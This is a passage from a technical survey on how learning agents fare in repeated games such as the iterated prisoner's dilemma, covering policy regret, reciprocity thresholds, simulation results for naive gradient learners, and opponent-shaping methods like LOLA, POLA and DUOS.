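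Suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds and both players know this. One best response to tit-for-tat is to play tit-for-tat through round 9 and defect in round 10, when the co-player can no longer retaliate. The co-player's best response to that is to defect from round 9, since it will face defection in round 10 anyway. Each further best response starts defecting one round earlier, so the tenth defects in every round. Backward induction reaches the same conclusion by reasoning from the last round to the first.

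Liu and colleagues cite a general result by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna. If a one-shot game has a unique equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of its finitely repeated version is to play that equilibrium in every round. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain best responses after every history, so no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out.) Cooperation can survive in a finitely repeated game if each player has a one-shot equilibrium that it prefers to its worst enforceable payoff, because the players can threaten to withhold that equilibrium in the final rounds. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, because its only equilibrium gives each player −2, which is also the worst enforceable payoff.

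This unravelling requires players who can count rounds. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly cooperative equilibria exist in the finitely repeated dilemma if each strategy must run on a machine with a limited number of internal states. A memory-one strategy cannot count rounds. Researchers usually avoid the unravelling by ending the game at random. Lerer and Peysakhovich, for example, ended it with probability 0.05 after each round.

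### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Even without a known last round, the way a learner judges its past play can make cooperation look like a mistake. Suppose player 1 has cooperated with a tit-for-tat player for $T$ rounds and earned −1 in each. Ordinary regret compares this with what defection would have earned against the same moves. The co-player cooperated every time, so defection earns 0 per round in this comparison, and player 1's total regret is $T$.

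But player 1 could not have earned that. If it had defected throughout, it would have earned 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of $-2(T-1)$. Over 100 rounds that is −198, compared with −100 for cooperation. Liu and colleagues use other payoffs in the same example and find that ordinary regret rises by 0.4 in every round of successful cooperation.

Policy regret corrects the comparison by asking what the co-player would have done in response to the alternative:

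$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T u_1\big(a,\;\text{co-player's move after } a,\dots,a\big)-\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\text{actual moves in round }t).$$

Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced the term "policy regret" in 2012. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo had already studied learners whose actions change their environment, comparing them with a learner that followed one expert's strategy throughout. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats policy regret as the natural benchmark for learners whose co-players adapt to their recent strategies.

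Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank player 1's choices in opposite orders:

| Player 1's play | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | −198 | 0 | 98 |

The conflict also holds for any mix of cooperation and defection. If player 1 cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds, a tit-for-tat opponent cooperates in the same number of rounds, give or take one. Player 1 then earns about $x-2$ per round. Its average ordinary regret is $x$ and its average policy regret is about $1-x$. These add up to about 1, so player 1 can't keep both low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that the same conflict arises in other settings where payoffs depend on the learner's past actions.

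A learner can reduce policy regret by keeping the same action for a block of rounds longer than the co-player's memory. Against tit-for-tat, a ten-round block of cooperation earns an average of −1 or −1.2 per round, depending on what the learner did in the previous block, while a block of defection earns −1.8 or −2. Comparing whole blocks therefore shows that cooperation earns more. Using blocks slows learning, however. If a learner observes only its own payoffs, its total policy regret over $T$ rounds can grow in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for ordinary regret.

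Blocks do not help against a co-player with unlimited memory. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the co-player commits in the first round either to repeating the learner's first move in every later round or to always playing the opposite of that move. The learner's first move therefore decides whether the co-player cooperates or defects for the rest of the game, but the learner has to make it before seeing which rule the co-player chose. A co-player that knows the learner's strategy can choose the rule that makes permanent defection at least as likely as not. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against such a co-player.

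Low policy regret allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Arora and colleagues showed that if both players use certain standard no-regret methods, including multiplicative weights, both also end up with low policy regret. Under their definition, policy regret depends on what would have happened if a player had used a different action for the last few rounds. Multiplicative weights adjusts its probabilities gradually, so a few rounds of cooperation would hardly affect it, and the player who cooperated would have gained almost nothing in return. Two such players can therefore defect forever with both low standard regret and low policy regret. More generally, Arora and colleagues proved that every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a possible outcome of play with low policy regret.

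In zero-sum games, the correction leaves the learner's goal unchanged. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers an opponent that always plays the most damaging reply to the learner's current strategy. To minimise policy regret against this opponent, the learner has to find the strategy with the best worst case, which is its equilibrium strategy.

### How much reciprocity makes cooperation pay

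The naive gradient learner with a memory-one strategy holds the co-player's strategy fixed, and that strategy includes the co-player's reactions, so the learner avoids the mistake of ordinary regret, which ignores them. Whether it learns to cooperate then depends on how strongly the co-player's current strategy rewards cooperation.

Discounting slightly changes Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for players who respond only to the co-player's last move. Let $p$ and $q$ be the co-player's probabilities of cooperating after player 1 cooperates and after it defects, and let $r=p-q$ measure the co-player's reciprocity. One more cooperative act costs player 1 one unit now and brings it $2r$ in the next round, or $2\gamma r$ after discounting. The co-player then forgets the move. Each cooperative act is therefore worth

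$$-1+2\gamma r.$$

This value is the same in every round and after every history, so a best response to such a co-player is to always cooperate if $r>1/(2\gamma)$ and always defect if $r$ is smaller. The threshold is about 0.52 at $\gamma=0.96$ and approaches Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of $r=1/2$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For tit-for-tat, $r=1$, and the condition reduces to the folk-theorem threshold of $\gamma\ge1/2$.

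A co-player that moves at random has $r=0$, so each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1. Suppose both players start by cooperating with probability one half in every situation, which makes all four outcomes equally likely. With $\gamma=0.96$, player 1's payoff gradient is −0.24 for each of its four response probabilities and −0.04 for its opening move, so its first gradient step lowers all five probabilities. The co-player has the same gradient and lowers its own five as well.

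The threshold is demanding. For example, if the co-player's $p$ and $q$ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that $p-q$ exceeds a threshold $s$ is $(1-s)^2/2$, which is 11.5% for $s=0.52$. If both players start this way, the chance that each initially faces a sufficiently reciprocal co-player is 1.3%.

More patience hardly improves these odds. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to one half, and the share of co-players who reciprocate enough rises only to 12.5%. Patience makes nearly every payoff pair in the folk theorem sustainable, but a random co-player is no more likely to reciprocate. A larger benefit from cooperation helps much more. If cooperating gives the other player ten times what the cooperator gives up, the threshold at $\gamma=0.96$ is about 0.10, and 40% of random co-players exceed it.

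### Where the strategies go next

Those percentages describe only the first step. Adaptive dynamics, a method from evolutionary theory, tracks how the strategies change after that. It assumes that everyone in a population uses the same strategy, and that this strategy keeps shifting in whichever direction would raise the payoff of a single individual who deviated slightly. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund applied it to $(p,q)$ strategies in 1990.

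For the payoffs used here and very patient players, the equations are short. A population with strategy $(p,q)$ cooperates in a share $y=q/(1-p+q)$ of rounds. Apart from a common positive factor, $p$ changes at the rate $(2r-1)y$ and $q$ at the rate $(2r-1)(1-y)$. The factor $2r-1$ is the value of a cooperative act. The other factor is how often each probability comes into use, since $p$ applies only after cooperation and $q$ only after defection. Dividing one rate by the other gives

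$$\frac{dp}{dq}=\frac{q}{1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)^2+q^2\ \text{stays constant.}$$

On a graph with $p$ and $q$ as its axes, tit-for-tat is the point $(1,0)$, and the equation describes a circle around it. The population can move along its circle but never gets closer to tit-for-tat. Both probabilities rise when $r > 1/2$ and fall when $r < 1/2$.

If the starting point is more than half a unit from tit-for-tat, the whole circle lies below the threshold and the population ends in complete defection. This happens for about 80% of starting points drawn uniformly at random. About 11% lead to complete cooperation, and the rest lead to points on the threshold, where cooperating and defecting earn the same and the population partly cooperates. Two separate learners would not stay at those points, because a small difference between their strategies would grow.

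Memory-one strategies also respond to the player's own last move, so the gradient can point towards cooperation after one outcome and defection after another. This helps explain why LaPorte and colleagues found that, with a benefit ten times the cost, all four cooperation probabilities rose for only about a fifth of the memory-one strategies they examined. The corresponding share is about 40% for strategies that react only to the co-player.

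McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied pairs of memory-one players with the payoffs used here. Each player tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff, rather than following a gradient. About 6% of pairs reached mutual cooperation from random starting strategies. The uniform-draw illustration can't predict that number because it leaves out the player's own last move and covers only the start. Still, both calculations indicate that cooperation is reachable from a small minority of starting points.

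### Why learners stay at always defect

Once both players always defect, neither can gain from a small change to its policy. The only situations that occur are the opening move and the round after mutual defection. With $\gamma=0.96$, player 1's gradient with respect to its probability of cooperating is −0.04 in the first and −0.96 in the second. The gradient for its responses to the other three outcomes is zero because those outcomes never happen. The learner therefore has no incentive to start rewarding cooperation, and until it does, the co-player cannot gain by cooperating.

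McAvoy and colleagues started some pairs of learners at always defect. They found that two selfish learners never stopped defecting, however large the benefit of cooperation was relative to its cost.

Larger changes by one player fail too. A player who switches alone to tit-for-tat earns −3 in the first round and −2 from then on, an average of −2.04. If both players switched, each would earn −1, but a learner that holds the co-player fixed never evaluates a joint change.

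Evolution in a large population is different, because tit-for-tat can spread there among defectors. Suppose a player meets a tit-for-tat player with probability $m$ and otherwise meets a defector. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat scores 0.92 more than always defecting ($-1$ rather than $-1.92$). Against a defector, it scores 0.04 less. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average once $m$ exceeds about 4%, so a small cluster of tit-for-tat players is enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this argument does not apply to a pair of learners. A mutant in a population may meet another mutant, but a learner in a pair always faces the same co-player.

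Their own experiment gave learners a favourable start and still produced little cooperation. They trained pairs of memory-one players by policy gradient, a method that estimates the payoff gradient from sampled games, and had the players treat the opening round as if both had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the experimenters lowered the temptation to defect until cooperating was the better choice even in a single round. However, the payoffs made cooperation risky. A player who cooperated with a defector lost one and a half times what the defector gained, so random early play especially discouraged cooperation.

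Cooperation based on tit-for-tat is also less secure than mutual defection once players occasionally move at random. A learner that faces a tit-for-tat player then gains by forgiving accidental defections more often, which lowers its own $r$. If its $r$ falls below 0.52, the co-player's gradient turns towards defection. Near always defect, by contrast, random moves only confirm that cooperation costs 1 and brings nothing back. (Grim trigger doesn't erode this way, because after a defection both players keep defecting and neither gains by forgiving.)

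Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes form a Nash equilibrium. Always cooperating earns the same against tit-for-tat as playing tit-for-tat does, so neither player can gain by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that the pair is not in equilibrium because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, but that response only ties with tit-for-tat. The tie still matters for learning, because a player's own payoff gives it no incentive to stay ready to punish defection.

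A pair can leave mutual defection if one player has a different aim. McAvoy and colleagues replaced one selfish learner with one that tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs were close, and to reduce the gap when they were not. This learner began to cooperate occasionally, though doing so lowered its own payoff, and learned to base its cooperation on what the selfish player did. Once it reciprocated strongly enough, cooperating became the selfish player's best response, and most pairs ended up cooperating.

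## Simulations of naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In simulations of the whole learning process, most pairs of naive learners with memory-one strategies end in mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, only a few percent reach mutual cooperation. The outcome depends heavily on how the learners start, and some that start out cooperating later stop.

### Gradient learners

Foerster and colleagues ran their naive gradient learners against each other 50 times with a discount factor of 0.96. In one version the learners calculated the gradient exactly, and in the other they estimated it from batches of 4,000 sampled games, keeping their strategies fixed within each batch.

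Both versions ended with an average payoff of −1.98 per round, compared with −2 for permanent mutual defection. Their standard deviations differ, which suggests that the 0.02 gap has a different cause in each version.

With exact gradients, the average payoff was −1.98 and the standard deviation was 0.14, which is what 50 runs would produce if 49 ended at −2 and one cooperative run ended at −1. Foerster and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in cooperation. With sampled gradients, the standard deviation was 0.00, so every run must have ended close to the average of −1.98. In the donation form of the game, that payoff means the players still cooperated about 2% of the time, and no pair had learned to cooperate.

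*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar et al., 2020) repeated the sampled-gradient experiment with the same payoffs and discount factor. Each game lasted 200 rounds, but the learners had no information about how many remained. The average payoff over 20 runs converged to −2.0.

### The same learners in matching pennies

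Foerster and colleagues also trained their naive learners on repeated matching pennies, with a discount factor of 0.9 because lower values made learning more stable in this game. The average payoff was 0, as it must be in a zero-sum game, where the two players' payoffs cancel out. The strategies were far from equilibrium. With exact gradients, none of the learners ended up playing the equilibrium strategy of showing heads half the time, and payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs. With sampled gradients, 13.2% of learners played the equilibrium strategy, and the standard deviation was 0.19.

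Most final strategies under exact gradients were nearly deterministic, which made them easy to exploit. Badjatiya and colleagues found that one learner consistently exploited the other. They call this outcome an equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the losing player could guarantee itself an expected payoff of 0 by choosing at random.

None of this contradicts the convergence theorems for zero-sum games, which concern a learner's average strategy, while these experiments measured the last one.

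The same learner therefore doesn't settle at the equilibrium in matching pennies, where whatever one player loses the other gains. It reliably settles at an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but that equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than if they had both cooperated.

### A hundred thousand random starts

Fifty runs are too few to measure a rare outcome. If 6% of pairs cooperated in the long run, a sample of 50 would contain at most one cooperative pair about 19% of the time.

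McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of learners, using a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.999. At each step, a learner tried changing one of its five probabilities by a random amount of up to 0.1. A run stopped when neither learner had accepted a change for 10,000 steps, and every run eventually stopped.

The overwhelming majority of pairs defected. About 6% reached mutual cooperation, and even fewer ended up taking turns, with one player cooperating while the other defected.

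Cooperation became more common when McAvoy and colleagues raised its benefit relative to its cost. Raising this ratio also reduces how much a co-player must reciprocate for cooperation to raise a learner's payoff. Even so, two selfish learners needed a substantial benefit-to-cost ratio to reach mutual cooperation with high probability.

In other games the same learners also tended to end up at an equilibrium of the single round:

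- In the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best response to a defector, one player often cooperated in every round while the other defected.
- In a game where cooperation is better whatever the co-player does, over 99% of runs ended in mutual cooperation, for a payoff of 1 each. Taking turns would have given each player 1.25.
- In a prisoner's dilemma where taking turns would have earned each player 4 and mutual cooperation 3, the learners typically failed to cooperate at all and earned 0.

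So although memory-one strategies allow for reciprocity, selfish learners mostly finish as if there were only one round.

A further simulation shows that selfish learners can learn to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues paired a selfish learner with a computer program whose strategy never changed. The learner began by cooperating with probability 0.35 in every situation and had 100 chances to revise its strategy. A generous program always cooperated after the learner cooperated, and sometimes after the learner defected. An extortionate program cooperated only about half to two thirds of the time after the learner cooperated, and never after the learner defected. The selfish learner became cooperative against both programs, whereas two selfish learners have difficulty learning to cooperate with each other.

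### A favourable first round

Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to make cooperation easier by having both players enter the first round as if they had just cooperated. This changes only what the players remember, so a player that cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation will still defect half the time in the first round.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's game, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets $w$, and the cooperator gets $-1.5w$. They varied $w$ and found robust cooperation only at $w=0.5$, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Two methods for turning the estimated gradient into an update gave similar results, although one was much more sensitive to the step size.

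They describe cooperation as the dominant choice at $w=0.5$, but under their payoff formula, a player facing a defector would earn more by defecting (0) than by cooperating (−0.75). The game is then a stag hunt, in which cooperating in a single round is better only if the co-player cooperates with probability above 60%.

The heavy penalty for cooperating alone also makes the prisoner's dilemmas in this experiment hard. At $w=2$, for example, cooperating with a co-player who moves at random earns 2 less per round on average than defecting. The difference is 1 in the game that Foerster and colleagues used, even though mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 1 in both games. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cooperative first round is not enough, but weaker evidence about dilemmas in which cooperating is less risky.

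### Starting points, update rules and discounting

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Start | Update | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Random strategies | Exact gradient | 0.96 | Average payoff −1.98 |
| Foerster and colleagues | Random strategies | Estimated gradient | 0.96 | Average payoff −1.98 |
| Badjatiya and colleagues | Random strategies | Estimated gradient | 0.96 | Average payoff −2.0 |
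| Lerer and Peysakhovich | First round follows mutual cooperation | Estimated gradient | 0.95 (chance of continuing) | Robust cooperation only outside the prisoner's dilemma |
| McAvoy and colleagues | Random strategies, often extreme | Random changes that raise own payoff | 0.999 (chance of continuing) | About 6% mutual cooperation |

The discount factors correspond to games of 20 to 1,000 rounds on average. None of these experiments varied only the discount factor, so they can't isolate its effect. In theory, the effect should be small, because raising the discount factor further barely lowers the reciprocity threshold.

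McAvoy and colleagues drew their starting probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of the draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution. Uniform draws gave similar results. But a rate such as 6% averages over starting points with very different chances of cooperation, since pairs that started at always defect had no chance of cooperating.

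*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) mapped how the outcome depends on the starting strategies in a simpler game, the stag hunt. Ordinary gradient learners started from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of strategies, and 27.0% of the starting points led to cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of learner stayed close to the lowest possible level of cooperation.

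The update rule also affects the outcome. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses players who move gradually towards a best response and occasionally explore by making a random move. For an intermediate range of discount factors, it proves that the share of starting points from which both players reach grim trigger is between 1/16 and 3/4, however quickly they adjust. These bounds correspond to one and twelve of the sixteen possible pairs of starting strategies. If the players are patient and explore little, partial updates can increase the share compared with full ones.

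Even a pair that learns grim trigger may earn little while it is still exploring. Suppose each player departs from its strategy in 1% of its moves. A single stray defection by either player ends cooperation, which restarts only if both players stray in the same round. The players therefore cooperate together in only about 0.5% of rounds, and their payoffs are close to those of two defectors until exploration stops.

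*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies a population in which more successful strategies become more common and no individual follows a gradient. Below a critical discount factor, every starting mix of strategies ends in pure defection. As players become more patient and can choose among longer sequences of moves, the share of starting mixes that end this way shrinks to zero.

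The simulations measure how often particular learners cooperate from particular starting points. The low cooperation rates for pairs of gradient learners and local searchers may not hold for other learning rules or for populations.

### How learners lose reciprocity

Naive learners are much more likely to cooperate if they start from conditional cooperation, but the cooperation may not last. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) studies this in a single-round prisoner's dilemma where players can predict each other's decisions. They update their strategies after each game, but a strategy responds to a prediction instead of to a past move.

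Four probabilities describe each player. With probability $a$ it acts on its prediction, cooperating with probability $g$ if it predicts cooperation and $f$ if it predicts defection. Otherwise it cooperates with probability $u$, whatever the co-player would do. If the players' overall chances of cooperating are $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

$$w_1=(1-a)u+a\big[f+(g-f)w_2\big].$$

Player 1's chance of cooperating thus rises by $r=a(g-f)$ for each unit increase in player 2's. The same kind of equation describes the long-run cooperation of players who react to each other's last move, where $r$ is their reciprocity. Hutter's payoffs also form a donation game, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 10 and raises the co-player's by 30, so a player gains overall from cooperating when the co-player's $r$ is above one third.

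Learners that started with all four probabilities near one half ended in mutual defection. In another experiment, Hutter started them close to conditional cooperation, with $a$, $u$ and $g$ at about 95% and $f$ at about 5%. This makes $r$ about 0.86, far above the threshold. The cooperation rate, averaged over 100 runs, was high at first but began to decline after a few hundred updates.

Each player initially cooperates with a probability of about 0.66. A player who acts on its prediction therefore cooperates about 64% of the time, while one who ignores the prediction cooperates 95% of the time. Because the co-player reciprocates strongly, cooperating more raises the player's payoff, so the gradient lowers $a$ and raises $f$. The player becomes more forgiving and less responsive to the co-player.

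Both changes reduce the player's reciprocity, which was the co-player's reason to cooperate. If only $a$ changed, the co-player's gradient would point towards defection once $a$ fell below 0.37. In Hutter's runs, $a$ fell first, and the probability of rewarding predicted cooperation declined as a result.

The decline may happen at a different speed in the iterated game, because players there can also respond to their own last move and have no separate option of ignoring a prediction. The incentive behind the decline is still present, though, and it erodes tit-for-tat when players sometimes move at random.

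In a large population, this growing forgiveness can stop before it destroys cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners who reacted only to their co-players' last moves. Each learner played all the others and then took a step that raised its average payoff. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, and the starting strategies were uniformly random. When all the learners used the same step size, the population ended in permanent defection. When their step sizes varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. This strategy almost always cooperates after cooperation and forgives about half of all defections, which puts reciprocity at the threshold of one half.

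Both populations first went through a phase in which almost nobody forgave a defection. The outcome then depended on how many players still reliably rewarded cooperation. Fast learners had mostly stopped doing so, but slow learners had changed less. A few strongly reciprocal players can have a large influence because two of them respond to each other over many rounds. For example, a player with a reciprocity of 0.95 might meet a co-player with the same reciprocity or one with none. When forgiveness is rare, the first co-player pulls it towards rewarding cooperation about 185 times as strongly as the second pulls it the other way, according to Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient formula.

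Wolfe and Plotkin proved sufficient conditions for the population to move to always defect or to tit-for-tat. These conditions depend on how reciprocity is distributed in this unforgiving phase. They also showed that a population can recover cooperation after a disturbance if its step sizes vary, and proved that it cannot if all its members have the same step size.

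## Experiments that change what the learner takes into account

If naive learners defect because their updates leave out their influence on what the co-player learns, then including that influence should change the outcome even if nothing else changes. Several research groups have tried this. Others kept the naive update for one player and changed the co-player's strategy or goal, which tests whether other changes can also affect the outcome.

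### Adding the co-player's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a rule called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), the first method of opponent shaping. A naive learner tries to raise $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA learner tries to raise what it will earn after the co-player has taken one naive step, $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size it assumes for the co-player. For a small step,

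$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1.$$

The co-player's step depends on $\theta^1$, because the co-player learns by playing against player 1. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ therefore gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1}_{\text{naive}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1}_{\text{influence}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\,\Delta\theta^2}_{\text{anticipation}}$$

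The matrices have one row for each of player 1's parameters and one column for each of player 2's. The influence term measures how a change in player 1's strategy would change the co-player's learning, and weights each of those changes by its value to player 1. The anticipation term only adjusts player 1's strategy to the co-player's expected update. LOLA keeps the first two terms and drops the anticipation term.

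In the single-round dilemma, the influence term is zero. Player 2 earns $2x-y-2$, so its gradient is −1 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 cannot influence player 2's update. Two LOLA learners would therefore defect, just as naive learners do.

In matching pennies, the influence term is not zero. If $X$ and $Y$ are again the players' probabilities of heads minus one half, player 1 earns $4XY$ and the influence term is $-16\eta X$, which pulls player 1 back towards showing heads half the time. At $\delta=\eta=0.1$, each pair of LOLA steps shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 7%, while naive steps of the same size increase it by about 8%.

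When two memory-one players in the iterated prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability one half in every situation and $\gamma=0.96$, the naive gradient is −0.24 for each of the four response probabilities. LOLA's influence term adds about $0.45\eta$ to the two that apply after the co-player has cooperated and subtracts the same amount from the two that apply after it has defected. So LOLA makes a player more reciprocal from the first step, but the player becomes more likely to cooperate after the co-player cooperates only if $\eta$ is above about 0.54 (with payoffs measured per round). Below that, all four probabilities fall, and the two that apply after the co-player defects fall faster.

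### What LOLA learners earned

With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round over 50 runs, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs. Foerster and colleagues classed 81.0% of the LOLA players as playing tit-for-tat, but they also classed 20.8% of the naive players that way, so the payoffs are the better guide. LOLA was less reliable when it estimated the gradients from sampled games, averaging −1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.34. In repeated matching pennies with exact gradients, 98.8% of the LOLA learners and none of the naive learners ended at the equilibrium strategy.

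A separate experiment mixed the two kinds of learner:

| Pair | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

One LOLA learner is enough to raise both players' payoffs. Solving the donation-game formulas for the mixed pair shows that the naive player cooperated in about 63% of rounds and the LOLA player in about 55%, so the LOLA player earned somewhat more. LOLA earns more than naive learning against either kind of co-player, so the choice between the two learning rules is not itself a dilemma.

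Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that its co-player is a LOLA learner. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA learner, less than the −1.04 that LOLA would have earned. They take this as a sign that players have no incentive to move to higher-order versions, though they don't prove this for learning rules in general.

### The Coin Game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing a single labelled move. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the Coin Game to study cooperation that takes a sequence of moves. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up a coin of either colour earns 1 point, but a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. A player who leaves the other's coin alone gives up 1 point and spares the other a loss of 2, the same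 ratio as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. If both players take coins of either colour, they each average 0 points.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, naive learners with recurrent neural networks collected coins of both colours indiscriminately. When LOLA learners had access to the weights of the co-player's network, about 80% of the coins they picked up were of their own colour. When they had to estimate those weights from observed moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that indiscriminate collecting would give. The pair's score falls more sharply, from 0.6 points per coin at 80% to 0.2 at 60%, out of a possible 1.

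### Where the LOLA update fails

A LOLA learner assumes that its co-player is naive, so when two LOLA learners play each other, both are wrong. Earlier researchers had suspected that this mistake also causes LOLA learners to sometimes abandon points where neither player could gain from a small change. In the Tandem game, players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and suffer losses of $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$. Each has a reason to raise its own number, but a high total adds to both players' losses. Naive learners stop when the total is 1, with combined losses of 0. Two LOLA learners with a step size of 0.1 reach a total of about 1.31 and combined losses of 0.82, because each expects the other to lower its number in response.

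Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested whether learners fail to preserve resting points because they assume a naive co-player. They trained neural networks to produce a consistent pair of update rules, in which each rule responds correctly to the step that the other will really take. Consistency helped learners settle down under a wider range of step sizes. But Willi and colleagues proved that no consistent pair of linear rules preserves more than one of the Tandem game's infinitely many resting points, so the assumption of a naive co-player can't be the cause.

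Their results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also depended heavily on the assumed step size, which they call the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 0.03, every method they compared learned mutual defection, including LOLA. At a rate of 1.0, the consistent rules came close to the highest possible total payoff, with strategies that only roughly resembled tit-for-tat. The calculation above would suggest an effect in this direction, because a learner that assumes its co-player will barely change its strategy has little incentive to influence it.

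Another result from Willi and colleagues separates the influence term from the anticipation term. In competitive gradient descent, each player's step takes account of the other's simultaneous step. They proved that, to first order, this method adds only the anticipation term, and that its further refinements add only more anticipation. In the iterated dilemma, it led to mutual defection even at the high look-ahead rate. So in this game, predicting the co-player's learning without trying to change it does not produce cooperation.

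LOLA has another weakness when a neural network represents the strategy, because its outcome depends on how strategies are written down. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A memory-one strategy is normally a list of five numbers, each controlling one probability of cooperating. They rewrote it so that the number for "I cooperated and the co-player defected" also entered the other four probabilities, with twice the weight and the opposite sign. This form can still express every strategy, but a step that makes the player less forgiving after that outcome now also makes it more cooperative in the other four cases. LOLA found tit-for-tat in the ordinary form but never in the rewritten one.

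Zhao and colleagues' fix, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes instead of how far the parameters move. The learner looks for a strategy that maximises its return after the co-player's response, minus a penalty for departing from its current behaviour, and it assumes that the co-player updates in the same way. Solving this problem exactly is usually impractical, so they approximated the solution with repeated gradient steps.

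Zhao and colleagues then tested networks that could remember the entire history of an iterated dilemma with the same benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2. LOLA pairs often learned to always defect. POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other but defected against a program that always defected, so their cooperation was conditional. In the Coin Game, POLA pairs came close to the highest cooperative score, while LOLA pairs soon learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues warn that this LOLA result is not directly comparable with the original one. POLA needs more simulated games per update than LOLA and has more settings to tune.

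### Shaping a co-player for one's own gain

A shaping method is designed to increase its own learner's payoff, whether or not the co-player benefits. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this clearly with DUOS, an update rule that was itself found by training. After every match of 20 rounds, a recurrent network takes in the player's own record of the match and outputs a change to each of the player's five cooperation probabilities. The researchers trained this network to maximise the player's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. In 40% of training lifetimes the co-player was a naive learner, in another 40% it was a copy of DUOS, and in the rest it almost always cooperated or almost always defected. A later stage added co-players trained to exploit the rule. After training, DUOS does not need access to the co-player's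 strategy, parameters or payoffs.

DUOS played a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90. Always defecting would have guaranteed the naive learner at least 1 per round. The naive learner followed its payoff gradient throughout, but that gradient depended on DUOS's strategy, which DUOS kept changing.

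Lee and colleagues checked this explanation by replaying each lifetime with DUOS's final strategy held fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original runs came from the way DUOS's strategy changed over time.

Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Pairs from separate training runs behaved similarly. But in the self-play part of training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of the two payoffs. This gave the copies a shared goal, so the result doesn't show that purely selfish shapers learn to cooperate.

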